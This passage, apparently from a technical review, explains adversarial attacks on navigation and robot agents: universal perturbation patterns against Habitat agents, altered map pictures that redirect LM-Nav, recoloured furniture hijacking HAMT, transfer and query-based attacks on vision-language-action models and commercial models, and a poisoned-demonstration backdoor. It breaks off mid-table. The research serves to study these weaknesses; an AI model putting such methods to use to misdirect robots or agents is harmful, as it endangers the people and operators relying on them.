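- Q_δ(s, a) is the total reward the agent can still expect after giving command a in state s, with the pattern still on. It measures how good the command is for the rest of the journey.
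- ∇_δ log π(a | s + δ) is the direction in which to change the pattern to make that command more probable. Backpropagation computes it from the network.
- 1/(1 − γ) is a constant, which changes the length of the step but not its direction.

The attacker moves δ in the direction opposite to this gradient. Commands that lead to high rewards then become less probable.

A change in the pattern affects the present command and, through it, every later state. Because of the theorem, the attacker doesn't have to trace the effect on later states through the simulator. The value of a state depends on the values of its commands, which depend in turn on the value of the next state, and so on. Expanding this chain, as the proof does, produces the same kind of term at each step, and together these terms are equivalent to weighting each state by how often the attacked agent visits it. The attacker therefore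 needs gradients of the policy but not of the building or the robot's motion.

An invented example shows what Q_δ adds. In an open room, "forward" is worth 9.0 and "left" 8.9, because the agent can easily turn back. At a doorway, "forward" is worth 9.0 and "left" only 3.0. If these are the only two commands, any probability that one loses goes to the other, so only the difference between their values matters. The difference is 0.1 in the room and 6.0 at the doorway, so the same shift in probability counts 60 times as much at the doorway.

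Ying and colleagues compare their methods with a plain universal pattern, adapted from image classification, that lacks both features. To make this pattern, the attacker collects images from normal journeys and looks for a pattern that makes the agent's preferred command less probable on average. Images from the room and the doorway count equally, and the attacker never collects images the agent would see after going wrong.

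### Reward UAP and Trajectory UAP

The theorem requires a value for Q_δ, which nobody knows exactly. The two universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) methods estimate it differently.

Reward UAP starts with an empty pattern and runs the agent for a few episodes. For each command, it adds up the discounted rewards that followed and uses the sum in place of Q_δ. It then updates the pattern and repeats the process with the new version. At the end, it scales the pattern to the full budget. Failed episodes are still informative because the reward in Habitat depends on the agent's progress in metres. If bad rewards followed a command, the update makes that command more probable. However, these sums vary a lot between episodes. The attacker can use the agent's own estimate of Q instead, but that estimate assumes there is no attack.

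Trajectory UAP needs less information, only whether the agent reached the goal. It replaces Q_δ with γ^(T−t) in successful episodes, where T is the last step and t is the current step, and with zero in failed episodes. Commands near the goal therefore have the most weight. With γ = 0.99, a command given 100 steps before the end has a weight of 0.37.

Trajectory UAP gives failed episodes zero weight, so it updates the pattern using only episodes in which the agent still succeeds. These become rarer as the pattern improves. Once the agent's success rate is down to 5%, there is a 77% chance that five new episodes contain no success, in which case the pattern doesn't change.

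### What the patterns did

Ying and colleagues attacked the PointGoal agents that Savva and colleagues had trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and released publicly. They used the colour-camera and depth-sensor versions and left the position readings untouched. The attacker had full access to the networks but used only five episodes to compute each pattern, whose root-mean-square size was 0.5 for colour images and 0.03 for depth images. The tests covered 100 episodes in Habitat's own small test set, 994 in Gibson and 495 in Matterport3D. These are the success rates:

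| Agent and test set | No attack | Plain pattern | Reward UAP | Trajectory UAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth, Habitat-test | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Depth, Gibson | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Depth, Matterport3D | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Colour, Habitat-test | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Colour, Gibson | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Colour, Matterport3D | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

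Trajectory UAP lowered the depth agent's success rate from 0.92 to 0.05 in Gibson and from 0.80 to 0.01 in Matterport3D. The colour agent's success rate fell from 0.83 to 0.01 in Gibson.

For comparison, the blind agent of Savva and colleagues succeeded in 62% of Gibson episodes and 35% of Matterport3D episodes. An agent that moved at random and stopped automatically at the goal succeeded in 3% and 1%. The attacked depth agents therefore did about as badly as the random one, although they were given the goal's exact direction at every step. The comparison is only rough, because the test episodes differ.

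The sharp contrast with the 99.8% success rate under random noise is between two separate studies. The agent in the noise study had a larger network and had trained for 5 billion steps, compared with 75 million for Ying and colleagues' agents. Ying and colleagues didn't test random patterns of the same size on their agents, so it isn't clear how much of the damage comes from choosing the pattern carefully.

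An agent can also fail an episode without taking a wrong route. Without the bonus for reaching the goal, Habitat's reward is metres of progress towards the goal minus 0.01 per command. If Ying and colleagues kept those two terms, their average rewards give a rough idea of where the agents ended up. Under the plain pattern, the colour agent in Matterport3D had a success rate of 0.00 but an average reward of 0.24. With at most 500 commands per episode, it would have ended up 0.2 to 5.2 m closer to the goal on average than where it started, so the pattern mostly kept it from finishing. In one of the published examples of Reward UAP, however, the depth or colour agent (the caption doesn't specify which) earned −14.38, which would put it at least 9.4 m further from the goal than where it started.

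### Does it help to model the journey?

Ying and colleagues claim that their methods do more damage than the plain pattern because they take the dynamics of navigation into account. Their results support this only in part. In Gibson, the depth agent scored 0.44 under the plain pattern but 0.09 and 0.05 under the new methods, and with 994 episodes this difference is far too large to be chance variation between episodes. On the Habitat test set, the plain pattern did just as well against the depth agent, which scored 0.48 under it and 0.49 under both new methods. In Matterport3D, the colour agent scored 0.00 under the plain pattern, slightly below the 0.01 and 0.02 it scored under the new methods.

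Success rates in Matterport3D were near zero, so they are weak evidence about which method is better. Average reward, which Reward UAP tries to lower, can still fall. For the colour agent in Matterport3D, it was −2.54 under Reward UAP and 0.24 under the plain pattern, which favours Reward UAP. But for the colour agent on the Habitat test set, the plain pattern lowered both success rate and average reward more than Reward UAP did.

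The best evidence for the theory comes from a test with more data. Ying and colleagues recomputed the patterns for the depth agent from 10 and 15 episodes and tested them on the 100 Habitat episodes:

| Episodes used to compute the pattern | Plain pattern | Reward UAP | Trajectory UAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| 15 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.47 |

Extra episodes did not make the plain pattern more effective, but Reward UAP cut the agent's success rate to 0.16 with 15 episodes. The theory predicts this if five episodes are too few to estimate Q_δ well. Trajectory UAP hardly improved, perhaps because it discards the failed episodes.

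With 100 test episodes, a success rate near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.05. The differences in the first row could easily be sampling error, but the gap between 0.16 and 0.49 is much too large for that. However, each figure seems to come from a single computed pattern, and no error bars show how much the result would change with another 15 episodes. The experiments also don't test Reward UAP's two new features separately, so it might do better because it weights commands by their consequences, because it collects images from the attacked agent's own journeys, or both.

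### Are newer agents as easy to mislead?

The agents in these experiments date from 2019 and are small by current standards. No one seems to have published a repeat of the comparison on newer navigation agents, and the 2025 survey *Safety of Embodied Navigation* describes research on attacks against such agents as relatively limited. Li and Jiang attack newer VLN agents with a single pattern designed to cause sustained deviations, but they use a different method that needs no gradients.

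The closest test on a newer design with memory comes from outside navigation. In *CIVA*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attacked DreamerV3, which condenses everything it has seen into an internal state and uses that state to choose its actions. They argue that this state dilutes isolated disturbances, so an attack that computes each frame's perturbation separately may struggle to build up an effect. In a simulated walking task, a fixed universal pattern lowered the reward by 23%, while an attack that recomputed the pattern for every frame, to change the agent's action as much as possible, lowered it by only 2%. In Pong, the frame-by-frame attack was more effective, lowering the reward by 67% compared with 14% for the fixed pattern.

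The researchers' own method takes a middle course by finding 32 basic patterns in advance and mixing them anew for each frame, with smoothing so that the mixture changes slowly. It lowered the reward by 26% in the walking task and 86% in Pong. Without smoothing, the reduction in the walking task was 27%, so slowing the changes added nothing. With 32 random basic patterns, it was only 7%. The choice of basic patterns evidently matters more than keeping the mixture steady. Each result is an average over just five episodes, and the Pong reversal alone is reason not to assume that a fixed pattern is the best attack on every agent with memory.

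### Attacking only the moments that matter

If some commands matter far more than others, an attacker could leave most images alone. An episode of L steps offers 2^L ways of choosing which ones to alter, far too many to try. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use a simple rule instead. At each step they calculate

c(s) = maxₐ π(a | s) − minₐ π(a | s)

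which is the gap between the probabilities of the agent's most and least preferred commands. They attack only when the gap exceeds a threshold, and they push the agent towards its least preferred command. In five Atari games, attacking an average of 25% of the steps did as much damage as attacking all of them.

In one game of Pong, the effect of altering the image depended on timing. At step 25, when the ball was far from the paddle, it had no effect on the score. At step 84, when the ball was close, it made the agent move down instead of up and miss. Timing may also explain why Kos and Song achieved little when they altered every tenth frame of Pong, since they chose those frames without regard to where the ball was.

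The rule picks steps where the agent is confident, and a confident agent usually has a wide decision margin. The attacker therefore needs a larger perturbation at the steps the rule treats as most harmful to flip. Confidence is also a doubtful sign of importance in navigation. In the middle of a corridor, an agent may give "forward" a probability of 99%, yet a wrong turn there adds only two commands to the route.

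Pan and colleagues judge the importance of a moment by the agent's Q values, its estimates of the future reward after each command. If the values differ widely, the choice of command matters. They state that altering the observation at a moment when the Q values have greater variance lowers the expected reward at least as much as altering it at a moment in the same episode when they have less. In the invented example above, the doorway would rank far ahead of the open room.

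Their experiment uses this ranking for a different purpose than *Tactics of Adversarial Attack* does. The attacker watches the first 60 frames, selects the 12 with the greatest variance, and computes one pattern from their average gradient. The attacker then adds this pattern to every later frame, so the selection saves computation but doesn't reduce the number of altered images. The victim was an agent driving a simulated car, the perturbation budget was ε = 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the score was the total reward over 500 frames.

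| Pattern added to the later frames | Total reward |
|---|---|
| None | 571 |
| Random noise | 604 |
| Computed from the 12 least critical frames | 303 |
| Computed from the 12 most critical frames | 30 |
| Computed from all 60 frames | 27 |

Random noise, a control missing from the navigation experiments, did no harm. A pattern made from the 12 most critical frames did nearly as much damage as one made from all 60, and much more than one made from the 12 least critical. Using too few frames weakened the attack, though. When the attacker watched only ten frames, a pattern made from the two most critical left the reward at 401, while one made from all ten reduced it to 9.

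These results show that critical frames work well for computing a pattern. They come from a single driving agent and don't directly test the claim about variance, which concerns a change to one observation. Neither study selected frames for an agent navigating a building.

The "stop" command is an obvious target in agents that use it to end an episode. An attacker needs to alter only one image to trigger a false "stop" far from the goal. To suppress the correct "stop", the attacker has to keep altering images for as long as the agent is near the goal, because the agent can still stop at the next unaltered one.

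## Can an attacker choose where the agent ends up?

An attacker who only wants an agent to fail can let it end up anywhere except its goal, but one who wants to choose where it ends up has to bring it to a particular place and make it stop there.

Suppose an attacker has an 80% chance of forcing the command it wants at each of six choices, the last of which is "stop". All six attempts succeed in 0.8⁶, or 26%, of episodes. If the attacker only wants the agent to fail, and the agent never recovers from an error, one forced mistake is enough, and at least one of the six attempts succeeds in more than 99.9% of episodes.

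An attacker who can watch the agent and change every image can correct for mistakes along the way. Lin and colleagues built such an attack, called the enchanting attack, for Atari games. At each step, the attacker samples 2,000 action sequences and uses a video-prediction network to forecast the screen each would lead to. The attacker keeps the 400 sequences that end closest to the target screen, samples again around those, and picks the best one after several rounds. The attacker then computes a perturbation that makes the agent take only the first action of that sequence, looks at the real next screen, and plans again. The agent reached the chosen state in more than 70% of attempts.

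To choose where the agent ends up, an attacker needs planning and a new perturbation at every frame. In the two main attacks on navigation agents, the attacker prepares everything beforehand, either by altering the agent's map or by recolouring a piece of furniture.

### An agent that plans its whole route at once

*LM-Nav* (Shah, Osiński and colleagues, 2022) describes a wheeled outdoor robot that follows written directions using a map made of photographs. Someone first drives the robot around the area. Each place where it took pictures becomes a node in the map, and links join nodes the robot can drive between.

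When the robot receives a command, a language model (GPT-3) extracts an ordered list of landmarks, such as "a white truck" and "a stop sign". A second model, CLIP, compares each landmark with the stored pictures. CLIP converts pictures and texts into lists of numbers called embeddings, and a picture and a fitting caption get similar embeddings. A search then looks for the route with the highest score:

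R = Σᵢ CLIP(v_tᵢ, ℓᵢ) − α · Σⱼ D(vⱼ, vⱼ₊₁)

The first sum measures how well each landmark ℓᵢ matches the node chosen for it. The second is the estimated travel time D between successive nodes, and α sets the penalty on that time. The route must match the landmarks in order, but one node may match several. The search works through the landmarks one at a time and keeps the best score of any route ending at each node.

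A third network drives the robot from node to node using GPS and the live camera. The live camera plays no part in choosing the route. Without an attack, the search chose a valid route for 9 of 10 commands on a smaller map and 8 of 10 on a larger one.

### Altering the pictures in the map

In *Malicious Path Manipulations via Exploitation of Representation Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language Navigation Systems*, Islam, Salman and colleagues (2024) attack LM-Nav by altering its stored pictures, not its live camera feed. LM-Nav chooses the route in one calculation, so the attacker doesn't have to force a series of separate commands.

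To change what a picture matches, they minimise the distance between two embeddings:

L(x₀ + Δx) = ½ ‖f(x₀ + Δx) − f(x_tg)‖²

Here x₀ is the original picture, Δx is the change to it, f is the part of CLIP that produces the embedding, and x_tg is the target. The target can be a different picture or a text. If it is a text, CLIP's text encoder produces the target embedding. In these experiments, the attacker lowers L by taking 12,000 gradient steps on the pixels. An earlier paper from the same group, *Unaligning Everything* (2024), uses the method to match pictures to arbitrary texts, including toxic ones.

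In the red-light example, the attack on the margin changed the order of two particular answers. Embedding matching instead changes the embedding, which is CLIP's description of the picture, so it affects any later calculation that relies on it.

The first stage of the route attack chooses which nodes the robot should mistake for landmarks. The attacker finds the shortest path from the robot's starting node to the chosen destination and compares every node on it with every landmark in the command. The attacker then uses dynamic programming to select the nodes that already match the landmarks best, in the right order. The last landmark is always assigned to the destination.

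In the second stage, the attacker alters the picture at each selected node to match its landmark's text more closely. Another node may still match better, perhaps because it shows a real stop sign. The attacker searches the whole map for such nodes and alters the picture at each one to resemble the picture that fits the landmark worst.

The links between nodes don't change, so the robot can drive every stretch of the false route, and nothing about the route needs to look like a malfunction.

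### A map with six nodes

In this invented example, the command is to pass a white truck and stop at a stop sign. From the start S, one road leads to A and then B, and another leads to C and then D. The robot loses 1 point for each of these four links it takes. A second stop sign stands at E, beyond B, and the robot loses another 5 points going from B to E. The attacker wants the robot to end up at D.

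| Node | Match to "white truck", before | After | Match to "stop sign", before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A | 9 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 9 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| E | 2 | 2 | 9.5 | 2 |

A route's score is the sum of its two matches minus its travel cost. The middle column below shows the scores after the attacker raises C and D but before it lowers anything.

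| Node for the truck, then for the stop sign | Travel cost | Before | C and D raised | A, B and E lowered too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 2 | **16** | **16** | 2 |
| A, then E | 7 | 11.5 | 11.5 | −3 |
| A, then back through S and C to D | 4 | 8 | 13 | 6 |
| C, then D | 2 | 4 | 14 | **14** |

Before the attack, the robot goes to B rather than E, which is a slightly better match but too far away. Raising the scores of C and D brings the attacker's route to 14 points, two short of the correct route. Lowering the competitors' scores then puts the attacker's route first.

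The attacker changed five of the six nodes, but lowering A alone would have been enough once C and D matched. The best alternative route would then have passed C and returned to B, for 13 points. Islam and colleagues say their method alters a minimal number of pictures, but their rule lowers every better match for a landmark, even one too far away to affect the route.

Suppose that making C resemble a truck had also raised its match to "stop sign" from 2 to 7.5. The robot could then count C for both landmarks and skip the last link, scoring 8 + 7.5 − 1 = 14.5. It would stop at C, which is away from its real goal and one node short of the attacker's.

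### Diverted every time, but not always to the right place

The real test used two maps that Shah and colleagues had built, with 278 and 241 nodes. The attackers tried to redirect ten routes on each, apparently towards a single destination per map.

| Result | Larger map (278 nodes) | Smaller map (241 nodes) |
|---|---|---|
| Route ended at a different node than intended | 100% | 100% |
| Altered nodes recognised as the intended landmarks | 91.7% | 79.9% |
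| Overlap with the attacker's planned path | 98.7% | 89.2% |
| Route ended at the attacker's node | 90% | 30% |

All 20 routes ended in the wrong place, but only 12 ended where the attacker wanted. Nine of those were on the larger map and three on the smaller. Islam and colleagues attribute the misses to how LM-Nav adds up its scores. On some routes, nodes altered for earlier landmarks scored so high that the search turned back to one of them instead of ending at the attacker's destination, much as in the example with C.

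With so many nodes on each map, even three arrivals out of ten are very unlikely to be luck. The 100% figure is harder to interpret because LM-Nav sometimes plans a wrong route without an attack, and Islam and colleagues don't report LM-Nav's results for the 20 commands on the unaltered maps. They also didn't test random changes of the same size.

The published results don't include the number of pictures changed, which matters for an attacker with limited access to the map. Each node has a front and a rear view, so the two maps contain 556 and 482 pictures. The attack selects a node for each landmark, and one example route had five landmarks while another had four. It also had to alter competing nodes, and there could be few or many of these, depending on how many places resemble a landmark.

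The attacker also has to know the command, or at least its landmarks and the starting point. The tests don't show whether changes made for one command would bring a robot with a different command to the same destination.

*Can Vision Foundation Models Navigate?* (2026) describes camera-only models that still navigate by searching a map of stored pictures, although at least one, NoMaD, can also explore without a map. These models compare the current picture with a goal picture and don't need CLIP to match landmark names, so an attacker would have to work out new alterations for their networks.

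### Recolouring an object in the building

In *Hijacking Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents with Adversarial Environmental Attacks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2024) changed the colours of one object in a simulated building, without altering the agent's stored data. They attacked HAMT, the transformer that chooses among neighbouring viewpoints. They tried to make an agent that reaches the object either stop immediately or follow a path of the attacker's choice to a place at least 3 m from the end of the instructed route.

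Some attacks use differentiable rendering, which lets gradients pass back through the process of drawing a 3D scene. The attacker can therefore calculate how the colours on an object's surface, and not just the pixels of one picture, affect the agent's choice. Because the same surface appears in several views, the attacker can look for colours that work as the agent moves past.

For an instruction I and an attacker's path v̂₀, v̂₁, … ending in "stop", the loss is

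L = −Σₜ ln π( v̂ₜ | I, path so far, observations so far )

The loss is low when the agent gives a high probability to every move on the attacker's path. The attacker averages the loss over several instructions whose correct routes pass the object, computes the gradient, and updates the object's colours. Each colour value must stay within ε = 0.3 of the original, on a scale from 0 to 1. This limit is nearly ten times the 8/255 used in the attack on driving planners, but it applies to only one object.

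Averaging over several instructions matters because the attacker doesn't know what the user will ask for. Each attack used at least five episodes, some to compute the colours and the rest to choose the best version. The test then used an instruction and an approach path that weren't in those episodes and that HAMT hadn't seen in training. The building was the same, so the tests show that an attack can carry over to new instructions, but not whether it would work in a new building.

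The loss for each move is calculated as if the agent had followed the attacker's path up to that point. During the test, however, the agent chooses its own moves, and if it leaves the path once, it reaches a view for which the attacker may never have fitted the colours.

### Stopping is easy, steering is not

Yang and colleagues tested 273 cases from Room-to-Room, covering 68 objects in 39 buildings, and 254 from RxR, a larger multilingual dataset set in the same collection of buildings. RxR has longer instructions (78 words on average instead of 29) and longer paths. The immediate-stop test left out cases where the correct route already ended at the object. These are the results for new instructions:

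| Outcome | Room-to-Room, no attack | Attack | RxR, no attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Attack aimed at stopping* | | | | |
| Agent stops at the object | 0.98% | 75.98% | 14.17% | 25.20% |
| *Attack aimed at a path* | | | | |
| Agent ends at the attacker's destination | 3.66% | 21.61% | 5.51% | 20.47% |
| Agent reaches that destination at any point | 11.36% | 38.46% | 35.43% | 78.74% |
| Agent ends at the instructed goal | 82.42% | 53.85% | 59.06% | 25.59% |

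In Room-to-Room, the attack made the agent stop in about three-quarters of cases but brought it to the chosen destination in only about a fifth. Testing on new instructions explains little of this gap, because the gap was also large on the instructions used to compute the colours, where the stopping attack succeeded 98.28% of the time and the path attack 30.26%. Forcing several moves in a row was evidently harder than forcing a stop.

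The path attack also caused more failures than successful redirections. At least 24% of the attacked agents in Room-to-Room, and at least 53% in RxR, ended at neither the user's goal nor the attacker's destination. Li and Jiang, who tried only to make the agent fail, report an attack success rate of 49.70% against HAMT. Their figure isn't directly comparable because they altered every frame and used different test conditions.

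In RxR, the agent reached the attacker's destination in 79% of cases but usually went on past it. Yang and colleagues suspect that HAMT had learned from RxR's long routes not to stop so soon. The attacker's routes, including the approach to the object, were two to three steps shorter than the usual training routes.

These comparisons account for the lower quality of the rendered scenes, because the unattacked agent also saw rendered images. They don't include a random recolouring of the same strength, so some of the drop in arrivals at the instructed goal, from 82% to 54%, might come from the object looking odd. Random colours are much less likely to explain a sixfold rise in arrivals at one chosen destination.

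More computing time can strengthen the attack. The main Room-to-Room attacks took 40 minutes each on one graphics processor. On a smaller sample of 147 cases, doubling the number of updates raised the share of cases in which the agent reached the attacker's destination from 19% to 27%, and tripling it brought no further gain. The number of views mattered even more. The attack succeeded in 4% of cases when the attacker rendered only the viewpoint at the object, and in 19% when the attacker also rendered the next two viewpoints.

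### Does it matter which object the attacker changes?

Yang and colleagues used only chairs, cabinets, tables, plants, sofas and TV monitors that filled at least 40% of one of the 36 pictures in a panorama. They compared the objects by measuring how closely the agent's path followed the path the attacker chose, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. The attack raised the Room-to-Room average from 31 to 47.

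Larger objects worked better. The score under attack rose by 0.59 for each extra percentage point of the picture that the object filled at the first viewpoint, and by 1.50 for each extra point in its average size over the views along the attacker's path. An object that stays in view for several moves seems to help more than one that is large only at the start.

Sofas added 15 points to the score and tables about 9. Yang and colleagues think this is at least partly because sofas and tables are big. The evidence for each category is weaker than the evidence for size (p = 0.028 for sofas and 0.042 for tables), and with six categories, one such result could easily arise by chance.

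They found no significant difference between objects that the instruction mentioned and objects that it didn't, so an attacker may not need to guess which furniture the user will name. Attacks tended to work better when the agent approached the object from more varied directions in the episodes used to compute the attack, but the evidence for this was weaker.

### What each attacker has to control

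| | Islam and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | Stored pictures in the map | Colours of one object |
| Model weights used | CLIP | HAMT |
| Other knowledge needed | The map, the starting node and the landmarks in the command | A 3D model of the building and sample instructions for routes past the object |
| When the change takes effect | When the agent plans its route | When the agent reaches the object |
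| Live camera feed | Untouched | Shows the altered object |

Someone who can edit a robot operator's map database could carry out the first attack remotely. The second requires access to the building, and the robot has to pass by. In the tests, the researchers moved HAMT along the correct route to the object before letting it choose its own moves, so their figures exclude journeys in which it would never have reached the object on its own.

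Islam and colleagues tested their attack on a workstation with recorded maps, not on a moving robot. Shah and colleagues had driven a real robot with LM-Nav, but without altered pictures. Yang and colleagues tested their attack only in simulated buildings, where the agent jumps between viewpoints, and they state that their work doesn't address real-world use.

Physical tests of other kinds of attack give some idea of how hard it is to steer an agent. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) describes a backdoor planted in a robot arm by adding two manipulated demonstrations to the 200 clean ones for each task. When the trigger, an extra blue cup, was on the table, the arm failed its instructed task in 72 of 80 trials but completed the attacker's task in only 46. Disrupting the arm was therefore easier than steering it, even for an attacker who controlled part of the training data.

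In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) steered simulated cars to a destination chosen by the attacker on 34 of 39 routes. They also tested the method on a small physical car. The attacker drives ahead of the victim car with a screen on the back of the attacking vehicle, watches how the victim responds, and changes the picture to correct the victim's course. They note that the victim may return to its original route if the attacker doesn't keep influencing it.

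## Does an attack need access to the model's internals?

An attacker who can't read a model's weights can't compute its gradient, but can still attack it in two ways. One, called transfer, is to compute the perturbation on a different model and hope that it also works on the target. This works well mainly between closely related models. The other is to send the target many altered images and keep the changes that worsen its output. This works more widely, but the published versions rely on feedback that an outsider would rarely get.

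### Computing the perturbation on another model

The linear example shows why transfer depends on how similar the two models are. The attacker moves each pixel value against the sign of its weight in the substitute model. Each change lowers the target's margin if the target's weight has the same sign and raises it if the signs differ. If all weights are the same size and a share p of the signs match, the net drop in the margin is (2p − 1) times the largest possible drop. In the earlier example, "forward" led by 0.6 and the largest possible drop at ε = 2/255 was 0.77.

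| Matching signs | Shift at ε = 2/255 | Budget needed to flip the command |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.77 | 1.6/255 |
| 89% | 0.60 | 2/255 |
| 60% | 0.15 | 7.8/255 |
| 50% | about 0 | none that is realistic |

*Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) gives a similar account of real networks. A perturbation transfers if the direction that raises the substitute's loss also raises the target's. Part of the substitute's gradient is specific to that model, and an attacker who gets no feedback from the target can't easily tell which part.

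Huang and colleagues' Atari attacks transferred between separately trained policies but lost some of their effect. The loss can be much greater between different families of large models. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) tested transfer between models used as web-browsing agents. Perturbations computed on one model succeeded in 81.2% to 93.5% of cases on closely related models, such as newer versions, but in only 4.5% to 23.8% of cases on other families.

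A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns an image and an instruction directly into robot movements, and its developers usually start from a public vision-language model. In *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker could succeed using only that public model. They tested simulated robot arms, not navigation agents, but their controls are better than those in most navigation studies.

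Their patch covers 5% of the image, at a random position. The attacker computes it to distort the ancestor's internal description of the picture and to weaken the link between the picture and words in the instruction, such as the name of the object to pick up. These are the success rates, averaged over four sets of tasks and, for the computed patch, five versions made with different random seeds:

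| Patch in view | OpenVLA | UniVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.75% | 93.08% | 96.6% |
| Plain grey | 48.15% | 74.35% | 94.4% |
| Random noise | 48.98% | 67.55% | 94.6% |
| Computed on the VLA's own ancestor | 33.20% | 45.95% | 93.6% |

The computed patch lowered OpenVLA's success rate by 36 points, but a meaningless patch lowered it by 20, so only about 15 points are due to the computation. A patch computed on LLaVA-1.5, which shares OpenVLA's language model but not its image encoder, left the success rate at 43.78%. A patch computed on PaliGemma, a less similar model, left it at 48.73%, about the same as with random noise.

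The attack had almost no effect on π0.5, even though the attacker used the right ancestor, PaliGemma. Pang and colleagues suggest that training changed more of the ancestor's weights, and that π0.5 smooths out disturbances because it refines each movement over many steps. They didn't test these explanations separately. A patch computed on OpenVLA with a different method lowered π0.5's success rate to 82.9%, further than any patch from PaliGemma did, so a patch's effect doesn't depend only on ancestry.

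Attackers can also try to make a patch less dependent on the substitute. In *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), the attacker adds a faint second perturbation to each training image to counteract the patch. The patch has to work despite this perturbation, which should favour visual features that many models share. Pang and colleagues adapted the method to their setting, leaving out the parts that need a VLA, and their version lowered OpenVLA's success rate to 41.5%.

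*VLA-Hijack* (2026) reports that the strongest earlier method caused an average failure rate of 37.53% on models other than the substitute. That is low, since OpenVLA failed 31% of its tasks in the tests above with no patch. The *VLA-Hijack* attack does better by disrupting how a VLA locates the robot's arm in the image, so it is of little use against a navigation agent whose camera shows no arm.

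Some navigation agents, including one version of MapGPT, use commercial models whose weights are secret. *ADVEDM* (2025) computed perturbations on four public image encoders at once, with ε = 16/255, and tested them on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5. The two versions of the attack succeeded about 20% and 30% less often than when the attacker had partial knowledge of the target. Li, Zhao and colleagues, in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, found that transferred attacks meant to produce a particular answer often fail on commercial models because the perturbation contains no recognisable content. They claim a success rate of over 90% for their own method against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. Neither result comes from a navigation task, and the *ADVEDM* test used only 100 still photographs.

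### Estimating the gradient from the target's answers

An attacker who can query the target doesn't need a substitute. One common method, natural evolution strategies (NES), tries K random changes u₁ … u_K to the current perturbation, measures the loss Lₖ for each, and estimates the gradient as an average:

ĝ ∝ (1/K) Σₖ (Lₖ − b) · uₖ

Here b is a reference value such as the average loss. Changes that give a higher loss than b get a positive weight, and those that give a lower loss get a negative one. The attacker steps along the estimate, or against it to lower the loss, and repeats.

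A camera image has so many pixel values that an attacker who tries a few random changes learns little about which direction of change works best. Attackers therefore search among patterns that can be described with fewer numbers. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) search through the compact internal codes of an image generator, which also keeps the patch looking like an ordinary picture. In the black-box version, the attacker sees only the movements that a robot arm's model chooses, not their probabilities.

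They report the following attack success rates on OpenVLA in simulation:

| Patch | Reported ASR |
|---|---|
| None | 23.5% |
| Ordinary picture, not computed to mislead | 39.5% |
| NES version of an earlier attack | 42.3% |
| Their attack, using only chosen movements | 86.0% |
| Their attack, using gradients | 100.0% |

This ASR evidently counts every failed episode, including the 23.5% of episodes that the arm fails without a patch. The NES attack is barely better than an ordinary picture. But Han and colleagues' own attack does far better than all three comparisons, which is good evidence that an attacker doesn't need gradients if they can query the model enough times. A patch computed by querying a version of OpenVLA trained on real-world data still had an ASR of 79.3% on the versions trained in simulation.

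### How AdvNav searches

AdvNav, Li and Jiang's black-box attack on agents that follow route instructions, queries the agent and alters its camera images. Other black-box attacks on these agents alter the building. *Shedding Light on VLN Robustness* changes the lighting, and *Disrupting Vision-Language Model-Driven Navigation Services via Adversarial Object Fusion* (2025) changes 3D objects.

AdvNav makes its patterns from Perlin noise, a computer-graphics technique for drawing smooth random textures such as clouds. A few parameters control the whole texture. For each instruction, the attacker starts with ten sets of parameters and goes through up to 20 rounds of the following steps:

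1. Add each of the ten textures separately to the best perturbation so far, and run a complete episode with each result.
2. Score the ten episodes.
3. Keep the best result if it improves on the previous perturbation. If none does, keep the old perturbation and subtract textures in the next round instead of adding them, or the reverse.
4. Make new textures by mixing the parameters of the two best ones and changing some at random. This is the genetic part of the search.

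The search can use up to 200 complete episodes to find a pattern for one instruction. Each round took about 32 seconds against HAMT, and the average attack took 6.77 rounds. That average probably covers only successful attacks, because about half of the attacks on HAMT failed, and counting those at 20 rounds each would bring the average to at least 10.

The scoring has two levels. The trajectory score measures the damage to the journey as a whole:

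G = λ · Norm(ΔNE) − (1 − λ) · Norm(ΔSPL)

ΔNE and ΔSPL are the changes in navigation error and SPL compared with the clean episode, Norm puts them on a similar scale, and λ is 0.5. G rises when the agent stops further from the goal or takes a less efficient route. But because Room-to-Room paths have only a few links, many patterns leave the route unchanged and score zero.

The action score picks up smaller effects:

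R = Σₜ (zₜ^wrong − zₜ^right)

At each step, z^right is the probability of the correct move and z^wrong is the highest probability of any incorrect move. Suppose the clean probabilities at one viewpoint are 0.70 and 0.20, and a pattern changes them to 0.48 and 0.42. The agent still makes the correct move, so G doesn't change, but this step's contribution to R rises from −0.50 to −0.06. The search can build on that pattern until the incorrect move becomes more probable than the correct one.

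The search ranks any pattern that makes the agent leave the correct route above one that only narrows the gap. It compares patterns in the first group by their gain in G and the rest by their gain in R.

### What AdvNav achieved

Li and Jiang tested HAMT on 2,349 Room-to-Room instructions in 11 buildings, and MapGPT with two vision-language models on 165 of these instructions. They compared AdvNav with three simpler perturbations, which they also tuned through repeated queries, with the same query budget. The attack success rate (ASR) counts only episodes that the agent completed with clean images.

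| Perturbation | HAMT | MapGPT with Qwen3-VL | MapGPT with GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|
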